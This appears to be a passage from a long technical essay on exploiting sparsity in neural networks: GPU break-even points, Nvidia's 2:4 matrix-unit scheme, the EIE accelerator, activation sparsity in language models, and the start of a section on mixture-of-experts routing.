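Graphics processors do dense arithmetic in matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores. One instruction tells a matrix unit to do 64 multiplications and additions. On Dally's figures for 16-bit numbers, each multiplication and addition takes about 2.2 picojoules, including its share of the instruction overhead. A program that picks out nonzero weights one at a time needs a separate instruction for each, which takes about 31.5 picojoules. This is 14 times as much energy per useful multiplication, so skipping zeros this way saves energy on arithmetic only when more than about 93% of the weights are zero.

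Even dense layers don't always keep a large matrix unit busy. Verhelst and colleagues describe how Google reduced the grids of multipliers in its chips from 256 by 256 to 128 by 128 so that fewer multipliers would sit idle. Scattered zeros leave many more multipliers idle than dense layers do.

Sparse software was also written for scientific programs rather than neural networks. The matrices in these programs are more than 99.9% zeros, often with the nonzero values close to the diagonal. Hoefler and colleagues note that programmers long saw no benefit in sparse computation when fewer than 99% of the values were zero. In one 2017 experiment they cite, an ordinary processor ran an 89% sparse AlexNet 25% more slowly than the dense version.

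The result depends heavily on how many inputs the processor handles at once. Han, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *EIE*, timed nine pruned layers on Nvidia's Titan X graphics processor. These are the times per image for an AlexNet layer that had lost 91% of its weights:

| Version | One image at a time | 64 images at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 243 microseconds | 8.9 microseconds |
| Sparse | 66 microseconds | 51.5 microseconds |

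The sparse version is 3.7 times as fast as the dense one with a single image, when reading the weights is the bottleneck. It takes 5.8 times as long as the dense one with 64 images, which share each reading of the weights. In the formula e/(1−s), e is 0.33 with one image and 0.016 with 64. The other eight layers, which were 75 to 96% sparse, were also faster than their dense versions with one image and slower with 64.

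Pruning to suit the processor lowers the sparsity needed to break even. Scalpel, a method from 2017, removes weights in blocks as wide as the processor's vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once. According to the survey, this lowered the break-even point from 70% to 50% on ARM microprocessors and from 50% to under 10% on Intel processors.

### Two weights in every four

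Nvidia took this idea further with the A100 in 2020 by building a pattern of zeros into the matrix unit itself. The 2:4 scheme works as follows:

1. Before the model runs, pruning leaves at most two nonzero weights in each group of four.
2. Software stores those two weights side by side, each with a two-bit number that gives its position in the group.
3. When the matrix unit reaches the group, it uses the position numbers to select the two matching activations out of four.
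4. The unit multiplies the two pairs and adds the products to a running total.

The top row of the twelve-weight matrix from the first section, (2, 0, 0, 1), fits the pattern. The software stores 2 and 1 with their positions, 0 and 3. The unit takes the values at those positions in the input (1, 4, 2, 3), which are 1 and 3, and computes 2×1 + 1×3 = 5. The middle row has only one nonzero weight, so the software stores a zero in the second slot. The whole matrix takes six multiplications, which is half the twelve needed for the dense version but two more than necessary.

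Memory shrinks by less than half because of the position numbers, which take 4 bits per group whatever the size of the weights.

| Bits per weight | Dense group | 2:4 group | Memory saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 bits | 36 bits | 1.78 times |
| 8 | 32 bits | 20 bits | 1.6 times |
| 4 | 16 bits | 12 bits | 1.33 times |

When a language model generates text for a single user, reading the weights takes most of the time, so the last column also shows the maximum speedup from 2:4 sparsity. As developers move to 4-bit weights, that limit falls from 1.78 to 1.33, even though the matrix unit's nominal gain stays at 2.

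### Measured speed

For large multiplications, Nvidia's hardware delivers the nominal gain. Shao and colleagues measured 2.03 to 2.08 times the dense speed on an A100 with 8-bit numbers. They measured more than 6 times the dense speed on a B200, but they attribute this to a slow baseline, because Nvidia had not yet tuned its dense 8-bit software for that chip.

A whole model gains less. Shao and colleagues built SlideSparse, which runs the milder 6:8 pattern on 2:4 hardware. It covers each block of eight weights with three overlapping windows of four (positions 0 to 3, 2 to 5 and 4 to 7). Each window takes two of the six nonzero weights, so it fits the 2:4 pattern. The chip processes twelve positions instead of eight, but at twice the speed, for a net speedup of 2/1.5, or 1.33 times. Whole models processed long prompts 1.29 to 1.34 times as fast as dense ones on an A100, and 1.18 to 1.19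 times as fast on the RTX 4090, a consumer card. When generating text for 64 to 512 users at once, they ran 1.07 to 1.21 times as fast.

The whole-model speed-up from ordinary 2:4 sparsity can be calculated from the same experiments. With the 6:8 pattern, Qwen2.5-7B processed prompts 1.33 times as fast as the dense model on an A100. This was 115% of the speed-up that Shao and colleagues predicted by dividing the 2:4 speed-up by 1.5, so the 2:4 speed-up was 1.33 / 1.15 × 1.5, or about 1.7. By Amdahl's law, doubling the speed of the multiplications makes the whole model 1.7 times as fast if multiplications took a little over four fifths of the dense model's running time. Calculating the 2:4 speed-up in the same way for the B200 gives at most about 1.35, so the sixfold figure for single multiplications cannot be used to predict how fast a whole model runs.

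A 1.7x speed-up is useful only if the model still works after losing half its weights, but 2:4 pruning badly damages recent language models unless developers retrain them.

### Rubin

Rubin, the generation of Nvidia chips after Blackwell, applies the 2:4 pattern to activations as well. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* lists 50 petaflops (thousand trillion operations a second) for 4-bit inference with sparsity and 35 for 4-bit training. If the training figure is the chip's dense speed, sparsity makes Rubin 1.43 times as fast, whereas Nvidia advertised a factor of 2 for earlier chips. The B200's peak was 20 petaflops with sparsity and therefore 10 without. On the same assumption, Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as the B200 on dense work and 2.5 times as fast on sparse work.

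Nvidia presented the feature as "adaptive sparsity" at Hot Chips, an annual conference on processors. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), the chip skips near-zero values in both the attention and feed-forward layers. Operators turn the feature on with a software setting, and Nvidia claims that most models need no changes or retraining.

As with other dynamic sparsity, a large batch still needs nearly every weight, so the chip does less arithmetic but reads almost as much from memory. Rubin's memory delivers 22 terabytes a second, so at 35 petaflops the chip can do about 1,600 operations for each byte it reads. A 4-bit weight occupies half a byte and is used in two operations per token, so arithmetic becomes the bottleneck only when about 400 tokens share each read of the weights. Long prompts easily exceed that, but Nvidia describes text generation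 as limited by memory.

Nvidia explains the method in most detail for attention. A first multiplication gives a score to each pair of tokens. A function called softmax then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and a second multiplication uses the shares to combine information from the tokens. On Rubin, the first multiplication stays dense. The chip then keeps two of every four scores and records their positions, so softmax and the second multiplication have half as many values to process. Nvidia says these two stages run about twice as fast. If all three stages previously took equal time, attention as a whole would run 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5), or 1.5, times as fast. Accuracy could suffer where three or four neighbouring tokens in the same group of four all matter, because the chip keeps only two of their scores.

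The evidence on accuracy comes from Nvidia, whose slides show sparse models scoring close to dense ones on several benchmarks. The slides also show nearly identical images from the sparse and dense versions of an image model, which ServeTheHome calls "just one handpicked data point". Similar accuracy is more plausible here than it would be for weights, because the chip selects what to drop separately for each input, while pruning removes a weight permanently.

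AMD's MI300 series also has sparse matrix units, according to *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Makers of chips for small devices have tried more flexible schemes. *Retrospective* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists a Samsung phone processor that skips zero activations and an Ambarella camera chip that handles both structured and unstructured weight sparsity. Nvidia's NVDLA design idles a multiplier when its weight has been pruned, which saves energy but not time.

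### Scattered weights on ordinary GPUs

Unstructured pruning harms a model less than 2:4 pruning, but GPU matrix units can't use it directly. Software can partly make up for this. Lu and colleagues recently reported the first GPU routine for unstructured weights that runs faster than dense multiplication, on an Nvidia H100, at the sparsity language models tolerate, which they put at around 50%.

Lu and colleagues' method relies on the fact that a matrix with half its weights set to zero almost fits the 2:4 pattern. If the zeros fall at random, a group of four has two nonzero weights on average, but a quarter of the groups have three and a sixteenth have four. The surplus is 0.25 × 1 + 0.0625 × 2 = 0.375 weights per group, or 19% of the nonzero weights. Groups with fewer than two leave as many slots empty. The method stores the surplus weights in these slots and records each move with two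 4-bit distances. In the models they tested, 17.7% of the nonzero weights had to move, close to what random zeros predict. Under 1% did not fit and went into a small separate matrix.

When the model runs, the GPU's general-purpose cores extract the moved weights and place them in a second 2:4 matrix while the matrix units work on the previous piece. Multiplying two 2:4 matrices takes about as long as multiplying one dense matrix, so the method saves no time on arithmetic and is faster only because it reads less data. By a rough count, every four 16-bit weights occupy 39 bits instead of 64, which limits the speedup over dense multiplication to about 1.6 times.

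The routine therefore helps when reading the weights is the bottleneck, as it was when Lu and colleagues tested single multiplications at batches of 16 and 32. For long prompts, where arithmetic is the bottleneck, it is slower than the dense routine. In the single-multiplication tests at 50% sparsity, it was up to 1.64 times as fast as SpInfer, a leading earlier routine. When running the whole OPT-30B model with a batch of 16, it produced 26% more tokens per second than SpInfer and used 21% less memory than the dense model.

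The break-even point for unstructured weight sparsity on a GPU has therefore fallen to about 50% for small batches. The useful range is still narrow, because language models deteriorate sharply above 70% sparsity without retraining.

### EIE and the sources of a 3,400-fold gain

A chip designed around scattered zeros can far outperform software on a GPU. The best-known example in the survey is EIE, the design for which Han and colleagues made the GPU timings above. They reported that it was 13 times as fast as the Titan X and 3,400 times as energy-efficient. The EIE figures come from simulations and a detailed circuit layout, although Hoefler and colleagues call it a silicon implementation. The GPU figures come from a real card.

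EIE has 64 small processors, each with its own memory. Each processor stores every 64th row of the weight matrix, so the first has rows 0, 64, 128 and so on. The chip scans the activations for the next nonzero one and sends it to all 64 processors along with its column number. Each processor looks up where that column starts and ends in its memory and reads the nonzero weights there. A weight takes up 8 bits. Four of them give the number of zeros since the last nonzero weight, and the other four select one of 16 shared values from a table. The processor multiplies that value by the activation and adds the product to the total for the weight's row. No processor reads the column for an activation that is zero.

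Some processors have more nonzero weights in a column than others. If all of them had to finish before the next activation arrived, processors would be idle about half the time. EIE queues up to eight activations at each processor, so a processor that finishes early can start on the next one. With these queues, a layer takes only about 10% longer than it would if the work were perfectly balanced.

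Han and colleagues trace the energy saving to four sources:

| Source | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in on-chip memory | 120 | 6.9 |
| Pruned weights | 10 | 3.3 |
| 4-bit codes instead of 32-bit weights | 8 | 3.0 |
| Skipped zero activations | 3 | 1.6 |

The product is 28,800, but the actual gain is 3,400, about an eighth as large. This is partly because storing and reading the index takes energy, and partly because EIE uses 45-nanometre transistors while the GPU uses 28-nanometre ones. The two kinds of sparsity account for a factor of 30, or a third of the doublings in the product, and on-chip memory accounts for almost half.

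Pruning is also part of the reason the weights fit in on-chip memory. The layers of AlexNet that EIE runs have about 59 million weights. Even at 4 bits each, these would take up 29 megabytes, and EIE has room for about 8. After pruning, the weights and their index take up 6 megabytes.

Pruning alone made the network run about 3 times as fast on the GPU, so EIE itself contributed a factor of about 4 to the 13-fold gain in speed. All of these figures are for one image at a time. When the GPU ran the dense network on 64 images together, it took less time per image than EIE on seven of the nine layers. Han and colleagues considered batches unsuitable for tasks such as spotting pedestrians from a car, where waiting for more images would be dangerous. But data centres do use batches, so the factor of 13 doesn't apply to them.

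EIE would keep most of its energy advantage if the GPU processed images in batches. EIE is 13 times as fast as the GPU and 3,400 times as energy-efficient, so it draws about 1/260 as much power, or 0.6 watts against roughly 155 for the GPU. If the GPU drew the same power while processing 64 images at once, it would still use nearly 200 times as much energy per image as EIE on the AlexNet layer in the first table.

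EIE's gain over another specialised chip is much smaller. It had 2.9 times the throughput and 19 times the energy efficiency of DaDianNao, an earlier accelerator that doesn't skip zeros. Much of the 3,400-fold gain over a 2015 GPU therefore comes from using special-purpose hardware, as GPUs did not yet have matrix units.

EIE's approach is hard to extend to language models. EIE stores a 4-bit index with every 4-bit weight it keeps, so Llama 3 8B at 50% sparsity would need 4 gigabytes for its 4 billion remaining weights. That is nearly 500 times EIE's weight memory, and the same amount the dense model would need with 4-bit weights. Looking back in 2023, Han and colleagues listed among the design's limits the 50% of storage that goes to the index and the difficulty of fitting 10 to 100 billion weights on a chip. They thought EIE's combination of 4-bit weights with 16-bit arithmetic had lasted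 better, and language models now commonly use it.

### What skipping costs

In EIE's layout, the circuits that multiply and add take up 0.5% of each processor's area and use 13% of its power. Looking up where columns start and end uses 20% of the power, and reading the weights with their indexes uses another 54%. Half of the bits read in this second step are index bits, so the overhead of locating weights uses nearly half of the power, more than three times as much as the arithmetic.

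A dense chip can spread such costs over many multipliers, but each EIE processor has only one. Han and colleagues say that this made the technique hard to transfer to processors, such as GPUs, that apply one instruction to many numbers at once. They also claim that special hardware makes sparse computation worthwhile at densities of up to 50%, while software needs densities far below 1%. Their own 2016 measurements contradict the claim about software for single inputs, since the GPU gained from sparsity at densities of 4 to 25%.

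Later accelerators for image networks extended the idea to convolutional layers, which EIE can't run. In their survey, Hoefler and colleagues report that several of these are 2 to 15 times as fast and use 2 to 10 times less energy. These gains are smaller than EIE's headline figures but closer to its results against DaDianNao. ESE, a design for speech recognition, ran on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. It was 3 times as fast as a Titan X and 11.5 times as energy-efficient. Training chips can also benefit. The survey describes Procrustes as up to 4 times as fast as dense training accelerators and 3.4 times as efficient.

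Designers have often gotten better results by restricting where zeros can occur. Cambricon-S, which prunes weights in blocks, was 1.7 times as fast and 1.4 times as energy-efficient as its predecessor Cambricon-X, which allowed zeros anywhere. Taka's review of newer designs in *Efficient Reconfigurable Architectures for Deep Learning* (2026) cites accelerators for structured sparsity that use up to 3.1 times less energy than the best unstructured ones. Xu, Banerjee and Gupta warn in *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) that the indexing and uneven workloads caused by irregular sparsity can cancel all of its energy savings.

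Hardware support for structured sparsity needs little extra area. FPGAs have no such support built in, but Taka designed a block for them that can switch between dense computation and the patterns 2:4, 1:3 and 1:4. He estimates that it would run pruned image networks up to 3.52 times as fast as a dense block, with up to 13.3% more area. The 1:4 pattern can exceed the twofold speedup limit of Nvidia's units, but only for networks that can lose three quarters of their weights.

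### The hardware lottery

Sparsity may deliver so little of its theoretical gain because the chips are poorly suited to it. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available hardware and software, and that better ideas can fail because they don't. Her main example is deep learning. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but general-purpose processors were badly suited to multiplying large matrices. The field advanced quickly only after researchers began using graphics processors (GPUs) built for video games. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

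According to Hooker, unstructured pruning compresses networks very well, but existing chips cannot exploit it. The economics of chip design make this hard to change. By her figures, a new chip costs 30 to 80 million dollars, takes two to three years to develop, and pays off only if demand lasts more than three years. Dense multiplication is therefore the safe choice for designers. Researchers then favour methods that run well on dense chips, which gives designers even less reason to build anything else.

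Another explanation is that designers considered sparsity but found too little of it to use. Hoefler and colleagues list 18 accelerators that support sparsity, published between 2016 and 2020. They describe these chips as built for the "relatively modest sparsity" of deep learning, and expect more radical designs to matter only if networks approach the 99.9% sparsity of scientific computing. At 50% sparsity, even a perfect chip would only double the speed.

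A designer also has to consider customers who run dense models. Suppose that support for 2:4 sparsity makes each multiplier 13% larger. A chip of the same size then has fewer multipliers and does dense work at 88% of the speed of a chip without this support. If sparse work runs twice as fast as dense work on the new chip, the chip is faster overall only when more than about 23% of the work, measured by its dense running time, is sparse. Circuits for unstructured sparsity take up more room, so a larger share of the work must be sparse to justify them.

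Hooker expected the next few generations of chips or software to fix the bias against unstructured pruning. Six years later, software can beat dense multiplication at 50% sparsity for small batches, but the matrix units in GPUs still support only the 2:4 sparsity pattern.

The history of 2:4 sparsity is a partial test of the two explanations. Hardware for it has been on sale since 2020 and works as advertised, but accuracy has remained an obstacle for language models, which suggests that chips were not the only problem. Hooker's side can answer that Nvidia chose the pattern to suit its matrix units, and that networks tolerate unstructured pruning better.

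Judging by the scaling experiments of Frantar and colleagues, even a chip that skipped every zero with no overhead would make language models at most about 2.6 times as efficient at equal quality. But those experiments pruned networks designed for dense hardware. If a quite different kind of network could work at 99% sparsity, few people would have had reason to look for it, because it would have run slowly on every chip they could buy.

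## Skipping inactive neurons

Language models can work at 99% sparsity if the zeros are in their activations rather than their weights. Most of these zeros are in the feed-forward layers. Skipping them saves far less than 99% of the running time, partly because the chip usually has to do some of the computation to locate them.

### How a zero saves work

A feed-forward layer multiplies its input by one matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a function such as ReLU to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix that shortens the list again. Each number in the long list is the output of one neuron, and a neuron is inactive when its output is zero. Here is a layer with two inputs, four neurons and two outputs, given the input (1, 2):

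```
neuron   incoming weights   sum   after ReLU   outgoing weights

  A          1   1            3        3            2  -1
  B          2  -3           -4        0            1   4
  C         -1   0           -1        0            3   1
  D          1  -1           -1        0           -2   2
```

Only neuron A is active, so the output is 3 × (2, −1) = (6, −3). The chip does not have to read or multiply the outgoing weights of B, C and D, which are three of the four rows of the second matrix. But it still needs all eight incoming weights to find out that those neurons are inactive. It therefore does 10 multiplications instead of 16, a gain of 1.6, whereas the ideal gain from 75% sparsity is 4. Even with almost every neuron inactive, the gain for this kind of layer stays below 2.

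Most recent models use a gated layer, which has three matrices of equal size. The gate matrix and the up matrix each produce one number per neuron. The layer applies its activation function to the gate number, multiplies the result by the up number, and passes the products through the down matrix. If ReLU sets a neuron's gate number to zero, the layer can skip that neuron's weights in both the up and down matrices. Only the gate matrix then needs a full computation, which raises the limit on the layer's speedup to a factor of 3.

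### Losing the zeros and getting them back

The original transformer, the design behind most language models, used ReLU. Later designers switched to smoother functions such as GELU and SiLU, often with gating (*ReLU Strikes Back*, 2023). These made training more stable and improved results, which is why designers adopted them, according to *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026). SiLU replaces a number x with x/(1 + e^−x), which turns neuron B's −4 into −0.07 instead of 0. It gives exactly zero only when x is zero, so almost every neuron stays active.

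Smoother functions seem to help only slightly. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained two versions of a model with 1.5 billion weights, which averaged 47.1% on seven tests with SiLU and 46.4% with ReLU. Squared ReLU, which also squares the positive numbers, may close that gap. Haziza, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Transformer Inference and Training with 2:4 Activation Sparsity*, found that it predicted text as well as gated SiLU in a model of the same size.

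Experimental results are mixed. In *Spark Transformer*, You, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested several activation functions in Google's Gemma-2 2B, training each version for a sixth of the usual time. Plain ReLU performed considerably worse than the original function. Squared ReLU avoided this large drop in quality but saved too few operations for their purposes.

With ReLU or squared ReLU, about half the neurons are inactive when training begins, since their input sums are as likely to be negative as positive. The share then rises quickly, even if nothing is added to training to increase it. Haziza and colleagues saw it reach 84 to 98%, depending on the layer, but did not explain why. Developers can raise it further by adding a penalty on large activations to the training loss. The survey *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) describes a similar penalty for fine-tuning models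 that are already trained.

Another method, top-k selection, keeps only the k largest activations for each token. Finding them normally requires sorting, and You et al. found that a standard routine made training more than ten times slower. They instead assume that the activations follow a bell curve and estimate a cutoff from their mean and standard deviation. A cutoff 1.41 standard deviations above the mean keeps 8% of the neurons.

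*BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of activations that were zero in two models that use squared ReLU, Modded-NanoGPT (a small GPT with 162 million weights) and Nvidia's Nemotron-H-8B. Nemotron's average share hardly varied with the text and never fell below 92% in 256 batches.

| Model | Source of the zeros | Inactive neurons | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modded-NanoGPT | Squared ReLU | 82% | Zhu and colleagues |
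| 1.5 billion weights, gated | ReLU | 84% | Cetin and colleagues |
| Spark Transformer, 2 billion weights | Top-k | 92% | You and colleagues |
| Nemotron-H-8B | Squared ReLU | 93% | Zhu and colleagues |
| 7 billion weights | Squared ReLU | 84–98% | Haziza and colleagues |
| 1.5 billion weights, gated | ReLU with a penalty | 99.5% | Cetin and colleagues |

These levels are much higher than the roughly 50% at which pruning starts to damage recent language models, because an inactive neuron, unlike a pruned weight, can still be used for the next token.

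Models already trained with SiLU have far fewer activations to spare. The simplest approach is to set every activation below a threshold to zero, as in TEAL, the method of *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (2024). Song, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *RoShift*, improved on it by first subtracting each neuron's typical value, which moves more activations close to zero, and correcting for the subtraction at the end of the layer. They averaged 11 tests over five models with 7 to 8 billion weights:

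| Sparsity | TEAL | RoShift |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 40% | 62.6% | 62.9% |
| 50% | 60.9% | 62.5% |
| 60% | 57.4% | 60.7% |

At 50% sparsity, the models generated text for one user 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as the dense versions on an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. This is close to the ideal twofold speedup. However, the corrections raised peak memory use by 29% for Llama-3.1-8B.

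### What 99.5% zeros gained

Cetin and colleagues at Sakana AI and Nvidia carried out the most thorough test of very sparse activations. They trained gated models with 0.5 to 2 billion weights on about 20 tokens per weight. In the sparse versions, they added to the loss a penalty of 0.00002 times the average size of the activations. In the 1.5-billion-weight model, this reduced the number of active neurons per token in each layer from 911 to 29, out of 5,632.

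To skip inactive neurons, the chip first has to pack the active ones together. ELLPACK, an older format, stores the nonzero values at the start of each row and pads the rows to equal length. This suits GPUs badly because a GPU computes a large matrix in rectangular tiles, each handled by a separate group of threads. No group has a whole row, so packing needs another pass through memory.

The researchers' format, TwELL, packs each tile separately. The threads that compute a tile also pack its nonzero values before writing them to memory. Every 256 neurons share 32 slots. One slot holds the number of active neurons, and each of the others can hold a 16-bit value with its 16-bit position. The packed list takes a quarter as much space as the dense one.

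A second routine then handles each token's active neurons one at a time. For each neuron, it does the following:

1. It reads the neuron's weights in the up matrix and multiplies them by the layer's input to get the up number.
2. It multiplies that number by the stored gate number.
3. It multiplies the neuron's weights in the down matrix by the result and adds them to the layer's output.

Training needs a different format, because the GPU has to keep the activations until it calculates the weight updates. A few tokens activate hundreds of neurons, and padding every row to fit them would waste most of the memory. The training format therefore stores the activations of tokens with up to 128 active neurons in a compact table and the rest in an ordinary dense matrix.

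Cetin and colleagues measured these changes relative to dense models on Nvidia's H100:

| Weights | Accuracy, dense | Accuracy, sparse | Inference speed | Energy per token | Training speed | Peak training memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.4% | 40.4% | +17.0% | −11.8% | −1.5% | −19.2% |
| 1 billion | 44.6% | 44.7% | +18.1% | −14.6% | +7.1% | −25.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 46.4% | 46.2% | +18.8% | −15.0% | +11.6% | −28.1% |
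| 2 billion | 49.1% | 48.8% | +20.5% | −17.0% | +21.9% | +22.3% |

The largest model used more memory because the researchers filled the space they had saved with more tokens to process at once. This probably explains part of its gain in training speed. The energy savings are about what the shorter running times would give at constant power.

The gains grew with model size, partly because larger models had fewer active neurons (24 per layer at 2 billion weights, compared with 39 at 0.5 billion). But companies usually deploy models larger than 2 billion weights, and the experiments did not include any of that size.

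The accuracy figures probably understate how much quality fell. On one of the seven tests, which has five answer choices, all the models scored about 20%, no better than guessing. The loss on text is a more sensitive measure, and it rose from 2.255 to 2.297 in the 1.5-billion-weight model. Lu's illustrative exponent of 0.063 allows a rough conversion of that rise into training computation. If all the loss is treated as avoidable, which favours the sparse model, a dense model could reach 2.297 with about a quarter less training computation. Cutting both the dense model's size and its training text by 14% would save that much and also make it run about 16% faster, nearly eliminating the sparse model's 19% advantage.

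Raising the penalty by half increased the gain in inference speed to 25.5% but lowered accuracy by a further 1.4 points, to 44.8%. Even at the recommended setting, more than 30% of the neurons were dead, meaning they stayed inactive for a whole training step of about a million tokens. Partly resetting the weights of dead neurons after each step reactivated most of them and raised accuracy slightly, to 46.6%, with the same number of active neurons per token.

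### From a factor of 194 to a factor of 1.2

With 29 of 5,632 neurons active, skipping the inactive ones would ideally cut the feed-forward layer's operations by a factor of 194. The chip still computes the whole gate matrix, however, which limits the reduction to a factor of about 3. The attention steps and the rest of the model don't get any faster, and the sparse routine runs on the GPU's general-purpose cores, which do arithmetic much more slowly than its matrix units. The measured speedup for the whole model was 1.19x.

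Making more neurons inactive would hardly speed up the model further. At the strongest penalty tested, fewer than one neuron per layer was active on average, yet the model ran only up to 30% faster. By Amdahl's law, this means the skipped work had taken about 23% of the dense model's running time. A larger speedup would require a faster way to find the active neurons or savings elsewhere in the model.

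Skipping inactive neurons is more useful on chips with weaker matrix units. Dense multiplications took about twice as long on Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 as on the H100, and Cetin and colleagues measured larger training speedups from skipping on the RTX PRO 6000.

### Predicting which neurons matter

Computing the gate first identifies the inactive neurons exactly, but it takes a third of the layer's computation. In a layer without a gate, computing the activations first takes half. Predicting the active neurons before the layer runs takes less computation.

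*Deja Vu* uses a small extra network for each prediction. A token's activations change slowly from one layer to the next, so the small network can use the input to an earlier step and run while the chip does other work. In Meta's OPT models, a token needed only about 5% of the neurons and 20% of the attention heads (the parallel units of the attention step). This is 85% sparsity overall, which would ideally give about a sevenfold gain. The measured gain for OPT-175B was a little over twofold. Communication between the eight GPUs took about 15% of the time, which alone would limit the gain to about sixfold.

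*Sparsing Law* (2024) reports a larger gain for a ReLU model with 2.4 billion weights. PowerInfer, a program that predicts which neurons will be active, ran the model 4.1 times as fast as llama.cpp, which computes every neuron. The programs may differ in other ways, so sparsity might not explain the whole speedup.

If the predictor selects an inactive neuron, the chip does some unnecessary work but the output is still correct, whereas missing an active neuron changes the output. Shrestha and colleagues tuned their predictors to find 99% of active neurons, which means computing some inactive ones as well. The predictors also need their own training, for which the team used 400,000 sample tokens.

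The Spark Transformer (You et al.) avoids the problem by making the selection part of the model. It scores each neuron using about half of the numbers in the layer's input, keeps the top 8%, and does the remaining calculations only for those. Scoring takes a quarter of the dense layer's operations, so the total is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.08 = 0.31 of the dense amount, a gain of 3.2. The model trains with this rule from the start, so there is no dense output that the selection could fail to reproduce.

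A version of Gemma-2 2B that skips inactive neurons performed about as well as the original and needed 2.5 times fewer operations per token, including savings in attention. For a single user, it generated text 1.25 to 1.40 times as fast on an Nvidia T4 and 1.35 to 1.79 times as fast on a 16-core processor.

### When many users share the weights

Batching erodes the saving in reading, because different tokens activate different neurons. The batch formula from the section on memory gives the share of the skippable weights that the chip still reads, if each token activates a random set of neurons:

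| Tokens in batch | 50% inactive | 93% inactive | 99.5% inactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 7% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 94% | 26% | 2% |
| 16 | 100% | 70% | 8% |
| 64 | 100% | 99% | 28% |
| 512 | 100% | 100% | 93% |

Applying thresholds to SiLU models therefore saves memory traffic mainly for a single user, while natural ReLU sparsity helps with up to perhaps a dozen users. The last column underestimates the savings for large batches, because more than 30% of the neurons in the model it describes were dead, and tokens from the same text tend to activate the same neurons.

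A system can also choose one set of neurons for the whole batch. *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* tests this by averaging the size of each activation over the batch. In one layer of Llama-2-7B, 38% sparsity for a batch of four tokens caused the same error as 60% for a single token. If each of the four tokens had independently skipped a random 60% of the weights, only 13% would have been skipped by all four and so left unread.

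The arithmetic saving remains at any batch size, but it shortens the running time only when arithmetic is the bottleneck. Cetin et al. measured their gains with thousands of tokens at once, so those gains came from doing less arithmetic. You et al. saw the same effect on a 4-core processor, where their model read prompts 1.86 times as fast in chunks of 64 tokens.

### Sparse activations in pretraining

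Pretraining processes very large batches, so it spends most of its time on arithmetic in the matrix units. The only sparsity pattern these units support is 2:4. Haziza and colleagues, at Meta, fit activations to it by keeping the two largest in every group of four. When 90% of the values are already zero, few groups have more than two nonzero values. If the zeros fell at random, this rule would drop 0.95% of the nonzero values, and they found about 1%. Their feed-forward layers ran up to 1.3 times as fast. *ELAS* (2026) applies the same rule when pretraining models with compressed, low-rank weight matrices.

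To skip more than half the work, *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (Madhyastha, Haziza and colleagues, 2026) uses 2:4 for the weights and a stricter pattern called Venom for the activations. For example, Venom might take 64 tokens and 32 neurons, keep the same 4 neurons for all 64 tokens, and then keep at most 2 of those 4 for each token. This leaves at most 2 values in 32, or about 94% sparsity, and the remaining columns fit the 2:4 hardware. Individual multiplications ran about 6 times as fast with Venom and 1.5 times as fast with 2:4.

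Venom works only if neighbouring tokens need similar neurons. The method clusters the neurons, assigns each token to the clusters that suit it, and reorders the tokens so that those with the same assignment are adjacent.

The researchers tested each kind of sparsity separately in a model with 1 billion weights, using it throughout training:

| What was sparse | Final training loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.758 |
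| Activations, 2:4 | 2.755 |
| Activations, Venom | 2.789 |
| Both weight matrices, 2:4 | 2.844 |

At the same 2:4 pattern, sparse activations did no harm, while sparse weights did the most damage of any version in the table.

The full method starts with sparse steps and finishes with dense ones to recover the lost quality. The 1-billion-weight model trained for 30,000 steps of each kind and matched the dense model's average accuracy of 52.7%. With 60,000 sparse steps and no dense ones, the average was 50.8%. A 7-billion-weight model also matched its dense counterpart, but it needed a larger share of dense training, with 10,000 sparse steps and 38,000 dense ones.

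Madhyastha and colleagues estimated training speed from timings of individual multiplications rather than full training runs. They estimated that a sparse step runs 2.2 times as fast as a dense one, so a run with equal numbers of each would be about 1.37 times as fast. They list a gain of 1.39 for the larger model, which cannot be right because only 21% of its steps were sparse. The gain would be at most 1.26 even if those steps took no time, and about 1.13 if they ran at 2.2 times the dense speed. Training ends with dense steps, so the finished model has dense weights and users get no benefit from the 2:4 weight pattern.

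Sparse activations can save memory in training even if the chip multiplies by every zero. BitSparse stores the nonzero activations with a bitmap and restores the full matrix when it is needed again. Zhu and colleagues calculate that this shrinks the stored feed-forward activations of Nemotron-H sevenfold, from 1,008 to 144 kilobytes per token. Other stored values don't shrink, so measured memory per token fell by only 30% for Nemotron-H and 31% for Modded-NanoGPT. Modded-NanoGPT, the smaller model, could then train on twice as many tokens at once, but each training step took almost exactly as long as before.

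## Using a few experts for each token

Skipping single neurons saves little time on a GPU, mainly because the chip must first find the inactive ones. A mixture of experts avoids this search by skipping neurons in blocks of thousands. Each expert is a whole feed-forward network, and the router chooses which experts to use before any of them runs.

### How a token reaches its experts

The router is a matrix with one row for each expert. For every token, the layer works as follows:

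1. The router multiplies its matrix by the token's activations. This gives one number per expert, which a simple function turns into a score between 0 and 1.
2. The router picks the k experts with the highest scores, a rule called top-k.
3. Each chosen expert processes the token's activations and produces an output.
4. The layer divides each chosen score by the sum of the chosen scores, multiplies each expert's output by the result, and adds up the products.

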